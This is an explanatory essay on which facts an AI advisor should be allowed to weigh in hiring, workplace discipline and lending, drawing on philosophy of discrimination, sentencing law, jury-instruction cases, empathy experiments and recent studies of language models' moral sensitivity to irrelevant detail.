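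Walzer seems right about the easy cases, since nobody who understands bookkeeping thinks a bookkeeper's star sign matters. But Dworkin is right that a shared understanding won't tell an employer whether it matters how long she is likely to stay. Someone has to state the purpose of the post, and whoever states it controls much of the result. A candidate's children are irrelevant if the purpose is to keep the accounts accurately, but may count as relevant if it is to fill the post for at least two years. If the instruction is as vague as "find the best fit for the company", the model has to supply a purpose, and the manager may never learn which one. So the person who sets up the advisor should write down the purpose of each post, in terms of the work, before opening any files.

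Even a purpose that everyone accepts can make objectionable considerations relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a restaurant owner who wants to make a profit and realises that racist customers will stay away if he hires staff of a certain race. Race is then relevant to his purpose. It would be irrelevant if he described the job more narrowly, as serving food well. But he has no reason to prefer the narrower description unless he already thinks that his customers' racism shouldn't count, and he can't reach that judgement by applying the purpose test.

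Williams imagined a society that opens its warrior class to anyone who does well in a test of strength. Strength is relevant to fighting, but the rich still win nearly all the places because the poor are undernourished. Williams thought it would be cynical to tell the poor that they now had an equal opportunity.

### When an unwelcome fact predicts

Williams also noticed that people who discriminate by race rarely give race itself as their reason. They say race goes along with something that would be relevant, such as irresponsibility. He thought these claims were very often rationalisations. Some correlations are real, though, and an employer who relies on one may have no hostility towards anybody. This is called *statistical discrimination*, which means using the average record of a group as evidence about one of its members.

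Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 per cent of parents of young children leave a firm within a year of joining, compared with 8 per cent of other people. The firm has 100 posts and 200 equally qualified applicants, half of them parents of young children. It can expect 12 departures if it hires the 100 parents and 8 if it hires the 100 others. Rejecting the parents would avoid 4 departures but turn away 88 people who would have stayed, or 22 for each departure avoided.

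The rule turns away 88 parents who would have stayed, but the firm has to reject 100 people whatever it does, and rejecting everyone without young children instead would turn away 92 who would have stayed. A better objection is that parenthood is a weak predictor of whether any one applicant will leave. Suppose each parent is paired at random with an applicant without young children. In about 81 pairs out of 100 both people would stay, and in 1 pair both would leave, so the firm's choice makes no difference to departures. In about 11 pairs only the parent would leave, so preferring the other applicant avoids a departure. In the remaining 7 pairs, the rule picks the one who leaves. If each departure costs the firm $10,000, the rule saves it an average of $400 per post.

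There is still a serious case for using the figure, because every selection criterion generalises. An employer who relies on a degree or a reference is judging an applicant by how people with similar records tend to perform, and some people with poor references would have done well. Hinsch (2022) argues in *Differences That Make a Difference* that statistical profiling is a universal feature of human thought and behaviour and is not wrongful in itself, though he accepts that a statistically sound profile may be objectionable on other grounds.

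Ignoring a real difference also does harm, often to people other than the employer or lender. When more employees leave, their colleagues have to cover for them. A lender that ignores a strong predictor of default has to recover its losses by charging other borrowers more interest. A manager who is forbidden to use an accurate fact may also rely on something worse, such as a hunch about which candidates seem settled.

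The strength of the prediction should also matter. If 60 per cent of parents left within a year, rejecting 100 of them would avoid 52 departures and turn away 40 people who would have stayed. Anyone who objects to the rule at 12 per cent should be able to say whether they would still object at 60 per cent.

### What might be wrong with using it

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen would look at the harm. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, discrimination is especially bad when it harms people who are already badly off, and the harm builds up over many decisions by many people. A firm that prefers applicants without children does a rejected mother little harm if another firm hires her, but if every firm in town has the same preference, she can't find work. AI advisors could make that more likely, because many firms may use the same model and so share any bias it has.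 At 60 per cent, someone who judges by harm might accept the rule, since it would prevent so many more departures.

Critics of the harm account ask about discrimination that seems to harm nobody. Suppose a man sacks a woman because of her sex, and she soon finds a better-paid job and never learns why she lost the first one. Many people would say he wronged her anyway. It is also unclear why a single employer should take the blame for a social pattern it adds almost nothing to.

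Deborah Hellman holds that a decision demeans people if its social meaning, in light of past treatment of their group, is that they have lower worth, and if the decision-maker has power over them. Employers long assumed that mothers belonged at home, so a rule against hiring mothers would demean them even if 60 per cent of them left. A rule based on the number of syllables in a surname would be silly but not demeaning. A rule against parents of both sexes is harder to place, because fathers have no comparable history of exclusion from work.

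Hellman's account has a practical advantage for judging AI advice because it doesn't depend on the decision-maker's state of mind. We can ask what a language model's recommendation would convey without first settling whether the model has attitudes. The main objection is that social meanings may not matter in themselves. For example, if a tourist uses a local slur without knowing what it means, and the word hurts nobody and the tourist wasn't careless, it is hard to say what was wrong with using it.

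Sophia Moreau thinks that discrimination wrongs people in several ways, one of which closely fits the job candidate's case. She argues that people can have a right to *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to decide things like where to work and how to present themselves without always having to treat one of their traits as a disadvantage. The candidate knew that an employer might hold her children against her, so she had to choose between explaining the gap in her work history and leaving readers to guess. She may also have worried about her career when deciding whether to have a second child. Excluding her children from the hiring decision would lift some of that burden.

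Moreau limits this right to cases where exercising it would not unduly set back the interests of others. Four extra departures among a hundred hires seem too few to defeat the candidate's claim, but 52 might be enough. Hellman and others doubt that deliberative freedom is a separate consideration at all. They argue that a trait weighs on someone's choices when people hold it against her in many parts of life, which is much the same as belonging to a subordinated group.

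People who object to statistical discrimination usually say that the employer failed to treat the candidate as an individual. Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) denies that the duty to do so requires anyone to give up generalising. His *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) argues that a person's individuality matters because she can shape her own life, and that others respect it by paying attention to what her self-defining choices reveal. The duty may require them to consider a fact, but it "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration".

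So the firm may start from the 12 per cent, but if the candidate's letter adds that she stayed nine years in her last job and has arranged full-time childcare, the firm has to let that change its estimate. An advisor that marks her down for having children and skips the rest of the letter fails to treat her as an individual, and so does a manager who deletes the letter to be safe. Eidelson's argument doesn't support excluding the fact that she has children. Having them may even be one of the self-defining choices he wants others to notice.

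Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, defend a more demanding view, that respecting individuality requires individualised evidence rather than purely statistical evidence. Their critics see no fundamental difference between the two, because individualised evidence also relies on generalisations about other people. The candidate's nine years in one job, for example, count in their favour only because people who stayed a long time in one job tend to stay in the next.

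Eidelson also has a broader theory that discrimination is wrong because it disrespects people by giving their interests less weight than other people's. This rules out a manager caring less about a woman's career because she is a woman, but it is less clear that it rules out consulting the leaving rates while caring equally about every applicant. Like Raz's standard, the theory is awkward to apply to a language model.

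### Whether the evidence is enough

Some philosophers trace the problem to belief. According to *moral encroachment*, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake, so a belief that might wrong someone needs more. Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that believing a diner will tip badly because of his race can wrong him, even if the statistics support the belief.

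Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), considers someone who infers that Jones is a janitor from the fact that most of the Salvadoreans at a school are janitors. Her concern is with *accepting* this conclusion, which means ruling out other possibilities when deciding what to do. She argues that accepting such a conclusion without adequate justification is worse because these mistakes repeatedly harm members of the same groups.

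Evidentialists hold that only evidence can justify a belief. A belief doesn't become less probable because it would be hurtful. Georgi Gardiner defends this position in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) and argues that we can recognise what is morally wrong with hurtful beliefs without changing the standard of evidence. She does this partly by looking at the wider understanding of the world that a belief belongs to. For example, someone may have the statistics about an office right and still have a badly distorted picture of what women do at work.

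The dispute matters less for the hiring case than for Jones. When 88 parents in 100 stay, neither theory permits the belief that a particular parent will leave, and an advisor that writes "she is likely to leave" has misread the figures. But the firm can rank the candidates using only the belief that a parent is four percentage points more likely to leave, which its records support. Moral encroachment counts against the ranking only if it also applies to beliefs about probabilities, which is a more disputed claim.

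An employer can instruct the advisor without choosing between all these theories. The law already deals with a rule against mothers alone. A rule against all parents is harder to judge, but at 12 per cent, ignoring parenthood looks like the better policy. The firm gives up little, while rejected parents may meet the same preference wherever they apply. The firm can also ask every candidate how long they expect to stay.

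At 60 per cent the choice would be much harder. If a consideration is excluded because the evidence for it is weak, the exclusion no longer holds once the evidence improves. Hellman's reason for excluding motherhood would still apply with better evidence, but Moreau's might not.

### Facts that carry other facts

If a firm tells its advisor to ignore parenthood, career gaps remain in the files as a proxy for it. A postcode can be a proxy for race in a city with segregated housing. But a proxy may also contain relevant information. After a three-year career gap, a bookkeeper may not know the current software.

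A firm with good records can try to separate the two by comparing people who share the excluded fact. It can check whether parents with a career gap leave more often than parents without one, and whether a gap makes a difference among everyone else. For a protected characteristic such as sex, it can make the same comparison among women and then among men. In the table, two invented firms have each hired 1,000 people, half of them parents of young children.

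| People hired | Number in each firm | Left within a year, Firm A | Left within a year, Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents with a gap | 300 | 36 (12%) | 34 (11.3%) |
| Parents without a gap | 200 | 24 (12%) | 18 (9%) |
| Others with a gap | 50 | 4 (8%) | 6 (12%) |
| Others without a gap | 450 | 36 (8%) | 42 (9.3%) |
| Everyone with a gap | 350 | 40 (11.4%) | 40 (11.4%) |
| Everyone without a gap | 650 | 60 (9.2%) | 60 (9.2%) |

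The bottom two rows are identical for both firms, so gaps considered alone appear to predict leaving equally well in each. In Firm A, though, a gap makes no difference among parents or among non-parents. It seems to predict leaving only because most people with gaps are parents, so an advisor that penalises gaps there is in effect penalising parenthood. In Firm B, people with gaps leave more often in both groups, and parenthood adds little once we know about gaps.

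Real records are rarely this clear. Even here, each firm has only 50 people with a gap who aren't parents, so the difference between 4 departures and 6 could easily be chance. Most employers have hired too few people to make the comparison. They can still ask what the proxy is supposed to indicate and check that directly. A short exercise will show whether someone's bookkeeping skills are out of date, whatever the reason for the gap. An employer worried about long commutes can ask about travel time and ignore the postcode.

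An AI advisor's opinion of career gaps can't replace a firm's records. Unless someone has given the advisor the firm's figures, its opinion comes from its training, which included many people's opinions about them. When it says that a gap suggests low commitment, it may be repeating a prejudice that nobody has checked against the firm's own employees.

The comparison is impossible with a perfect proxy. If every parent had a gap and nobody else did, there would be no parents without gaps to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a firm that sacks everyone under five foot ten, in a world where all women are shorter than that and all men are taller. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this direct discrimination, but an advisor's instructions should treat such a proxy as the excluded fact itself.

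A proxy that passes the comparison may still be a bad reason for a decision. In Firm B, a rule against career gaps would exclude 60 per cent of parents and 10 per cent of everyone else. Hellman argues that a neutral criterion can compound an earlier injustice, as when an employer selects on education after discrimination has kept a minority out of good schools. Some career gaps also result from injustice. If a woman stopped work because her employer refused to let her return part-time, the next firm adds to that injustice when it rejects her for the gap. The firm can hardly claim that it needed to use the gap if it could have learned what it needed to know from a half-hour bookkeeping exercise.

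## Deciding whether hardship and family circumstances may count

Hardship is more difficult to handle than a career gap because it may be a proper ground for a decision, but the words that establish it also arouse pity.

### One sentence, three uses

Hardship described in a file can be evidence about a criterion the decision-maker already applies, count as mitigation under the rules, or merely prompt sympathy.

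The same sentence about hardship can be evidence, mitigation and a cause of sympathy. Suppose an employee facing dismissal for lateness writes, "My mother had a stroke in March, and I couldn't leave her alone in the mornings until her carer started in June." The carer's start date is evidence that he will be punctual from now on. If the firm's disciplinary rules provide for a warning when an employee has been caring for a sick relative, his caring for his mother also counts as mitigation. Most readers will feel sorry for them both, whatever the rules are.

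Small changes to the sentence separate these uses. The table assumes that the firm's rule covers relatives only.

| Change to the sentence | Evidence about future lateness | Mitigation | Pull on sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He adds that his mother cried whenever he left | same | same | stronger |
| The carer has not started yet | worse for him | same | stronger |
| He was looking after a neighbour | same | none under this rule | perhaps weaker |

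When the carer has not started, the man's situation is sadder, but he is also more likely to be late next month. An advisor that becomes more lenient because of that change alone is probably responding to pity, since the evidence supports less leniency.

An advisor therefore can't give "the mother's illness" a single weight. An instruction to ignore or consider hardship applies to all three uses at once, so the manager has to specify what the hardship may be used for.

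### Family ties in criminal sentencing

Criminal courts have written rules on whether and how a defendant's family circumstances may affect a sentence, and these rules differ. In US federal courts, sentencing guidelines give a range of months in prison, based mainly on the offence and the defendant's criminal record. For many years, judges could go outside that range by making a "departure" on grounds described in the guidelines. Under Section 5H1.6, family ties and responsibilities were "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a departure was warranted.

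The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) preserves the old rules on how far personal facts could affect a sentence. Race, sex, religion and socio-economic status were "not relevant" to a sentence. A disadvantaged upbringing could never justify a sentence outside the guideline range. Facts that were "not ordinarily relevant", such as family ties, could count only if present to an exceptional degree. For certain sexual offences and crimes against children, even exceptional family ties could not bring a sentence below the range.

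A defendant who asked for a shorter sentence because his family depended on him had to meet four conditions:

- Prison would cause a substantial, direct and specific loss of essential care or financial support.
- The loss would substantially exceed the harm that imprisonment ordinarily does to a family.
- No effective programme was reasonably available to make up for it.
- The departure would actually address the loss.

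The judge also had to consider how serious the offence was and whether the defendant had involved or endangered the family. The suffering a child ordinarily experiences when a parent goes to prison was not enough. Family hardship could change the sentence only if it passed a high threshold, so the rule neither excluded hardship entirely nor weighed it like an ordinary factor.

The Commission deleted section 5H1.6, along with the rest of the departure system, effective November 1, 2025. It described the change as "outcome neutral". Since the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges had increasingly gone outside the range through a "variance", under a statute that requires them to consider the defendant's history and characteristics. A judge who would have granted a departure for family reasons can still grant a variance on the same facts.

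Even after the deletion, the guideline range leaves out family ties, because Congress told the Commission that they are generally inappropriate grounds for recommending a prison term or its length. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Simplification Summary Chart* (2025) explains that this restriction binds the Commission and not the sentencing judge. An advisor should therefore leave out a defendant's children when calculating the range, but consider them if the judge asks what sentence to impose. It should also not quote "not ordinarily relevant" as current text, a mistake a language model might make if it learned the guidelines from older documents.

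The same Commission has been more willing to consider family circumstances once a person has been sentenced. Its 2007 guidance, quoted in Criminal Legal News' *Federal Sentencing Guidelines Undergo Substantial Amendments*, listed them among the possible "extraordinary and compelling reasons" for reducing a prisoner's sentence.

England and Wales start from the opposite presumption and list being the sole or primary carer for dependent relatives as a mitigating factor. According to the Sentencing Council's *M14A Sole carer*, a court should not imprison someone on the borderline of custody if the effect on dependants would make prison disproportionate to the aims of sentencing. If prison is unavoidable, the effect on dependants may still shorten the sentence or help the court decide whether to suspend it. The factor carries less weight for serious offences that warrant a long prison term. The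 Sentencing Council's *Expanded Explanation for sole or primary carer for dependant relatives*, in effect from October 2019, also warns courts against counting the same circumstance twice.

The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments, response to consultation* (2024) adds factors for pregnancy and maternity and for a "difficult and/or deprived background" to the Council's list of personal circumstances. The old American guidelines ruled out a disadvantaged upbringing as a ground for departure.

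Each approach has a drawback. If courts spare parents, a childless defendant may go to prison for an offence that earns a mother a community sentence, but imprisoning the mother takes a caregiver away from a child who did nothing wrong. An AI advisor needs to know which court it is advising, and at which stage, because it can't find the correct answer by averaging what it has read about the two systems.

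The English carer factor also allows leniency because a sentence harms dependants, even if they had nothing to do with the crime. Other mitigation reduces the blame for what the person did. Both reasons may apply to the employee, since caring for his mother made him late and his dismissal would hurt her. If he had overslept, his dismissal would hurt her just as much, but her illness would not excuse the lateness. A firm that writes a rule about carers should make clear whether the rule covers both situations.

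### Telling jurors not to be swayed by sympathy

A manager who wants an advisor to resist sad stories may tell it to ignore sympathy. In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a similar instruction that a trial judge had given jurors in a death penalty case. A jury had convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a 15-year-old girl. Before the jurors chose between death and a lesser penalty, the judge told them to weigh the aggravating and mitigating circumstances. He added that they "must not be swayed by mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or public opinion.

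Brown's lawyers had called 13 witnesses at this stage, including relatives who described his peaceful nature and a psychiatrist who traced the killing to shame and fear. Brown himself asked the jury for mercy. California's Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because it thought the instruction stopped jurors from responding to this evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a reasonable juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean only sympathy "totally divorced from the evidence". He thought nobody would suppose, after three days of testimony in Brown's favour, that the judge wanted the jury to disregard it all. He also thought that emotions unrelated to the evidence were far more likely to turn a jury against a defendant than to help him.

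Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that evidence about a defendant's background matters because it can arouse sympathy. California had conceded that jurors could feel sympathy tied to the evidence and said it wanted to exclude only the "untethered" kind, but Brennan pointed out that the instruction didn't make this distinction. A juror could read "mere" as applying only to "sentiment", which would mean the instruction banned all sympathy. If "mere" applied to every word in the list, the instruction would seem to permit prejudice tied to the evidence, which nobody could have intended.

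Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority but shared part of Brennan's worry. She thought a disadvantaged background or a mental problem matters because it may make someone less culpable, and that a sentence should be "a reasoned moral response" to the person and the crime. But she accepted that jurors told to put emotion aside might wrongly conclude that they must also ignore the mitigating evidence. She wanted the California court to check whether the instructions as a whole, together with what the prosecutor had told the jury, had left that impression. In *Saffle v. Parks* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated O'Connor's phrase when it rejected another prisoner's challenge to an instruction against sympathy.

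These rulings establish that the Constitution permits such an instruction, but not how actual jurors understood it, because the majority asked only what a reasonable juror would have thought. Someone configuring an advisor can choose clearer wording and should take O'Connor's worry seriously. "Ignore sympathy" doesn't specify whether the model may still consider the mother's stroke. A clearer instruction would name the circumstance that counts, such as caring for a sick relative, and add that how movingly the employee describes it makes no difference.

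### Listing the factors in workplace discipline

Employers can also give decision-makers a list of what to weigh. The best-known American example comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the Board drew twelve factors from earlier court rulings and civil service decisions on penalties, according to its *Determining the Penalty*.

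The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, lists these factors in *The Douglas Factors*. They include the seriousness of the offence, the employee's record, the penalties other employees received, the potential for rehabilitation and whether a milder sanction would work. The eleventh factor covers mitigating circumstances "such as unusual job tensions, personality problems, mental impairment, harassment", and provocation by others.

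The list doesn't mention family hardship, but the words "such as" leave room for it. Hardship could also count in other ways. The carer's start in June bears on the employee's potential for rehabilitation, and his reason for being late bears on whether the offence was intentional. An advisor would therefore be wrong to treat the mother's stroke as irrelevant just because the list doesn't include the word "family".

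For more than forty years, federal managers had to consider whichever of these factors were relevant. *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026), a final rule the Merit Systems Protection Board published in September 2026, ends the requirement to consider the twelve factors in every case. The Board will ask whether a penalty is "within the tolerable limits of reasonableness" in all the circumstances, and will give the agency's choice substantial deference. The rule took effect on October 5, according to FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*, and appeals already pending on that date continue under the old framework.

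The Board insists that the new rule doesn't make any of the old factors irrelevant. Mitigating circumstances still count wherever they are material, and an agency that ignores important evidence of them risks losing on appeal. The Board wanted to end the practice of reciting all twelve factors in every decision and then arguing on appeal about whether someone had missed one. It pointed out that the *Douglas* decision itself had called the list incomplete and had assigned the factors no weights.

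Many of the roughly 676 commenters opposed the change. One wrote that "a standard that requires nothing in particular protects nothing in particular." Others argued that the list prompted managers to look for mitigating information before deciding. The Board answered that managers still have to gather it, because the agency must prove that its penalty is reasonable.

The commenters' point is especially strong for AI advice. A manager who pastes in a log of late arrivals and asks a model whether dismissal would be reasonable may get a sensible answer about the log. But nothing in that request would lead the manager or the model to find out why the employee was late. A short list of things to check would help, provided nobody treats it as complete.

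The new rule also keeps the requirement that an agency relying on an aggravating factor tell the employee in advance so that he can respond. This matters when hardship counts against him. For example, an advisor might predict that an employee will keep arriving late because his mother still has no carer. A fair manager would put this prediction to him before acting on it, since he may have arranged for a sister to help.

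### Equal treatment and mercy

An old philosophical dispute underlies these institutional differences. Justice seems to require treating like cases alike, but mercy seems to allow a decision-maker to spare one person what another equally guilty person has to bear.

In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raises the problem that a judge's mercy seems to be either something justice already requires or a departure from justice. If a judge gives a lighter sentence because a defendant's hard life made him less blameworthy, the judge has recognised a relevant difference, which Murphy thinks is simply what justice requires. If the judge is lenient without any relevant difference, the judge treats others unjustly.

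Murphy thinks mercy is easier to justify in private relations than in criminal punishment. A creditor may forgive a debt out of compassion because it is owed to the creditor, but a judge may not waive a punishment for that reason because the claim to punish belongs to the state.

Martha Nussbaum defends a larger role for mercy in her essay "Equity and Mercy" (1993). She starts from Aristotle's idea of *equity*, which corrects a general rule in cases its author did not foresee. She takes from the Roman philosopher Seneca the idea of a judge who finds someone guilty and then examines the life that led to the offence before fixing the penalty. Nussbaum compares such a judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's history closely enough to see the obstacles the character faced. She thinks such attention will tend to make judges more lenient, because people often do wrong under pressures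 that a bare description of the act leaves out.

Murphy could accept much of this as justice adapted to the individual. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether rules can capture the relevant differences in advance. Nussbaum's reader may notice something in a life that no list of factors includes. But two careful readers may notice different things, and people would then get different penalties for the same conduct. In *Brown*, O'Connor described the same tension between controlling a jury's discretion with clear standards and letting it consider everything relevant about the individual.

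Murphy's point about the creditor seems decisive for an AI advisor. The lender may forgive the loan applicant's shortfall because the lender's own money is at risk, but the advisor has no money at risk, so it is not entitled to forgive the shortfall. On Nussbaum's argument, the advisor's job is instead to make sure the loan officer learns of circumstances that the rule's writers did not foresee.

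The psychologist Daniel Batson defines *empathic concern* as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need" and argues that it gives people an unselfish wish to help that person (*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009). *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson, 1995) reports two experiments he ran with colleagues on whether that wish can also make people unfair when they feel for one person but their decision affects several.

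In one of them, 60 students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for help from a charity that tried to improve the lives of such children. The researchers had invented both the girl and the charity, but the students didn't know this. The researchers asked half of the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. Every student could then move her off the waiting list and into a group that would get help immediately. This would make other children wait longer, although they ranked above her because they had greater needs, had less time to live or had applied earlier.

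Of the students who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had listened objectively. In the other experiment, students assigned one person to a pleasant task and another to an unpleasant one. Those who felt empathy for one of the two were more likely to abandon a fair method, such as tossing a coin, and give that person the pleasant task. They tended to agree afterwards that this favouritism was less fair.

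The waiting-list experiment was small, but a gap of 40 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. A third of the listeners who were asked to be objective still moved Sheri. Hearing the interview may have affected them anyway, though the study had no comparison group that knew only her place on the list.

The results don't show that empathy is always a mistake. Sheri's illness was a good reason to help her, and the charity had already counted it when it placed her on the list. The students who moved her up in effect counted it again, without hearing from any of the children she overtook. An AI advisor may be in a similar position when it reads one applicant's letter and nothing comparable from the others, though only tests on language models can show whether they respond as the students did.

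### Three questions about the lateness case

An advisor, or the person who sets it up, can ask three questions before letting hardship affect a recommendation. Does the institution accept this kind of hardship as a reason? Has anyone verified the facts? Would the advisor also count it for someone equally burdened who didn't mention it?

Suppose an employee has been late 14 times this year, and the firm normally dismisses people after 12. Its rules provide for a final warning instead if they were late because they were caring for a sick relative. The hardship should count here because the firm's rules recognise it.

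One objection to asking about recognition is that institutions can be unjust or slow. Solicitors Journal's *Leniency for drug mules* describes a woman named Fascina, whom an English court sentenced for a drug offence in January 2012. A guideline that took effect on February 27 would have let the court consider that she was the main carer for her grandmother in Ghana. Her grandmother presumably needed the same care before and after that date, but Fascina could not benefit from the guideline on appeal because she had been sentenced a few weeks too early.

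The objection shows that recognition is a poor test of what is just, but it is a better test of what an advisor may do on its own authority. If the firm's rules don't mention carers, the advisor shouldn't invent an exception, but it shouldn't treat the omission as a prohibition either. It can tell the manager what penalty the firm would normally impose, report the mother's stroke and ask whether the firm wants to make allowance for it.

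There is a good argument that the firm should. Dismissal for misconduct is partly a judgement of blame, and someone who could not safely leave his mother alone is less to blame than someone who overslept. This is O'Connor's reasoning about culpability, extended to a minor offence. It applies less well to the loan applicant, because a lender that refuses a loan isn't blaming anyone.

It would be unfair to treat him like someone who overslept, even though his colleagues had to cover for him whatever the reason, and a firm that excuses carers will soon get similar requests from employees with long commutes or recent bereavements. The firm can limit these problems by defining the exception narrowly and giving it an end date.

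Verification matters because a known exception gives people a reason to claim it falsely. Guildhall Chambers' *Mitigating in the modern world considering the new sentencing guidelines* (2024) warns that listing another new English sentencing factor, an offender's prospects of work, training or education, may encourage fabrication. It suggests that courts ask for evidence and be at least sceptical when there is none.

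An advisor can compare the employee's account with the rest of the file, though it can't telephone a hospital. If the attendance log shows one late arrival before the stroke in March, 12 between then and the carer's start in June, and one since, the dates fit his story. They don't prove it, since he could have made up the story to fit the log. The advisor can recommend a final warning on condition that the manager confirms the carer's start date, for instance from the care agency's first invoice.

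Demanding proof can be unfair to those who find it hardest to produce. A son who looks after his mother without help from an agency has no invoices to show, and a daughter may not want her employer to see her father's medical records. Managers also tend to accept their own attendance logs without question while asking employees to document everything. The firm should ask for no more proof than it requires for other facts of similar importance, and should accept a short statement from a relative or doctor when there is no other evidence.

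Nor can proof make a sympathy cue admissible, however thoroughly the loan applicant documents the loss of her home.

The question about the equally burdened person addresses the unfairness Batson's students produced. A colleague with the same 14 late arrivals may have been nursing his father and consider this nobody's business. If the firm warns the employee who wrote a letter and dismisses the one who kept quiet, its decisions depend on who was willing to write about their circumstances.

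The question works better as a check on the advisor's reasons than as a condition for leniency. The advisor can't know about a burden that nobody mentioned, and dismissing the employee who wrote because a colleague might have kept quiet about a similar burden would harm him without helping the colleague. But if the colleague's file contains only the entry "cared for father, March to June", the advisor should recommend the same warning for him. If it would recommend a warning only after reading a moving letter, it isn't applying the firm's rule about carers.

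The firm could reduce the silence by sending everyone a standard form, before it dismisses them for lateness, that asks whether caring for a relative contributed. Similarly, the Sentencing Council tells English courts to make sure they have all relevant information about dependent children before they pass sentence. Prison Reform Trust's *Sentencing Council expanded explanations in sentencing guidelines consultation* goes further, proposing that courts presume in favour of adjourning for a full report whenever a defendant has dependent children, so that the information doesn't depend on what the defendant thinks to mention.

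Some employees will leave a standard form blank because they don't trust the firm with the answer, and others will resent the question. In hiring, the same form would probably do more harm than good. It would give the employer information about every applicant's children and sick parents, which the employer may have no proper use for and some managers will hold against the candidate. An employer that needs someone at their desk by nine can ask every candidate whether they can work those hours.

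## Whether the model can sort the considerations itself

A manager can paste a candidate's file into a model and ask for a recommendation without explaining which facts matter, or the employer can list beforehand what counts and what doesn't. The list takes work and will never be complete, because applicants mention things nobody expected. If models could reliably tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, most of that work would be unnecessary.

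*Moral sensitivity* is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a case. An AI advisor needs it to notice that a bookkeeping course is a qualification, even if the candidate mentions it in the middle of a paragraph about her children.

A sensible recommendation doesn't prove that a model can sort the considerations itself. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A model may convincingly repeat what people usually write about mothers and career gaps and still go wrong on an unfamiliar case. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the co-author Joshua May, gives an example of a detail that matters and one that doesn't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but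 may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should change details of both kinds and check that only the ones that matter affect the model's answer.

### Tidy cases and noisy ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests make the task too easy. Unlike a personnel file, a typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses words such as "steal" that signal what is wrong, and ends with a question that spells out the dilemma.

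For each case, the researchers asked six models and a group of lay people to name up to five morally relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one matters, recommend an action, and say what further information would help. Several hundred other people then compared the answers two at a time.

The first experiment used 12 published cases. The second used 12 new ones, and the researchers removed loaded words from these and added irrelevant details. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a home where the children are thin, their clothes have holes and boxes cover the floor. The text also mentions that the day is warm, a train is passing and the volunteer is tall. He has already told his boss what he saw, and she has told him not to tell anyone else. He must decide what more to do, if anything.

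The table shows how often each model's list of features would beat the lay person's, calculated from the study's estimates. A dash means the study found no significant difference.

| Model | Tidy cases | Noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

On the tidy cases, no model did worse than the lay people at any of the five tasks. On the noisy ones, three models were worse at identifying the relevant features, though none was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the lay people.

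The researchers compared each model's first attempt with the best of several lay answers for each case, so the lay answers were better than typical ones. The two experiments also used different cases, so the models may have struggled with the subject matter as well as the clutter. GPT-4o did fairly well on the noisy cases, but it had rewritten those cases itself. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how a model an employer would buy now would perform.

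### Adding clutter to the same case

The same group's next study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and ran every case with and without the clutter. It presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. In one, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, while her father wants to keep the family's yearly ritual of dividing up the work.

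The researchers added irrelevant material in three ways. They put an unrelated passage before the case, worked extra details such as a ticking clock into the story, or placed the case after an unrelated chat. Eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then listed every morally relevant feature they could find in each version.

The researchers measured how similar these lists were in meaning rather than grading them. A separate language model converted each feature into a long string of numbers representing its meaning, so that two features with nearly the same meaning would get a similarity score close to 1. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the closest feature in the other and averaged the scores. Lists from the clean and cluttered versions of a case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57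 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller and older model scored near or below the unrelated-case range in several conditions, so the method can detect a failure.

The number of features was less stable. It changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and clutter type, counting pleasant, neutral and unpleasant passages separately. The researchers think the models were mostly dividing the same content into more or fewer items, but acknowledge that some changes may be real differences that their measure is too coarse to detect.

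An average can hide a mistake that an employer cares about. Suppose a model lists ten features for the cluttered version of a file. Nine match the clean list at 0.87, and the tenth, "she has small children", matches nothing and scores 0.60. The average is 0.84, typical of the results in the study, even though the model has added a consideration the employer wanted to exclude.

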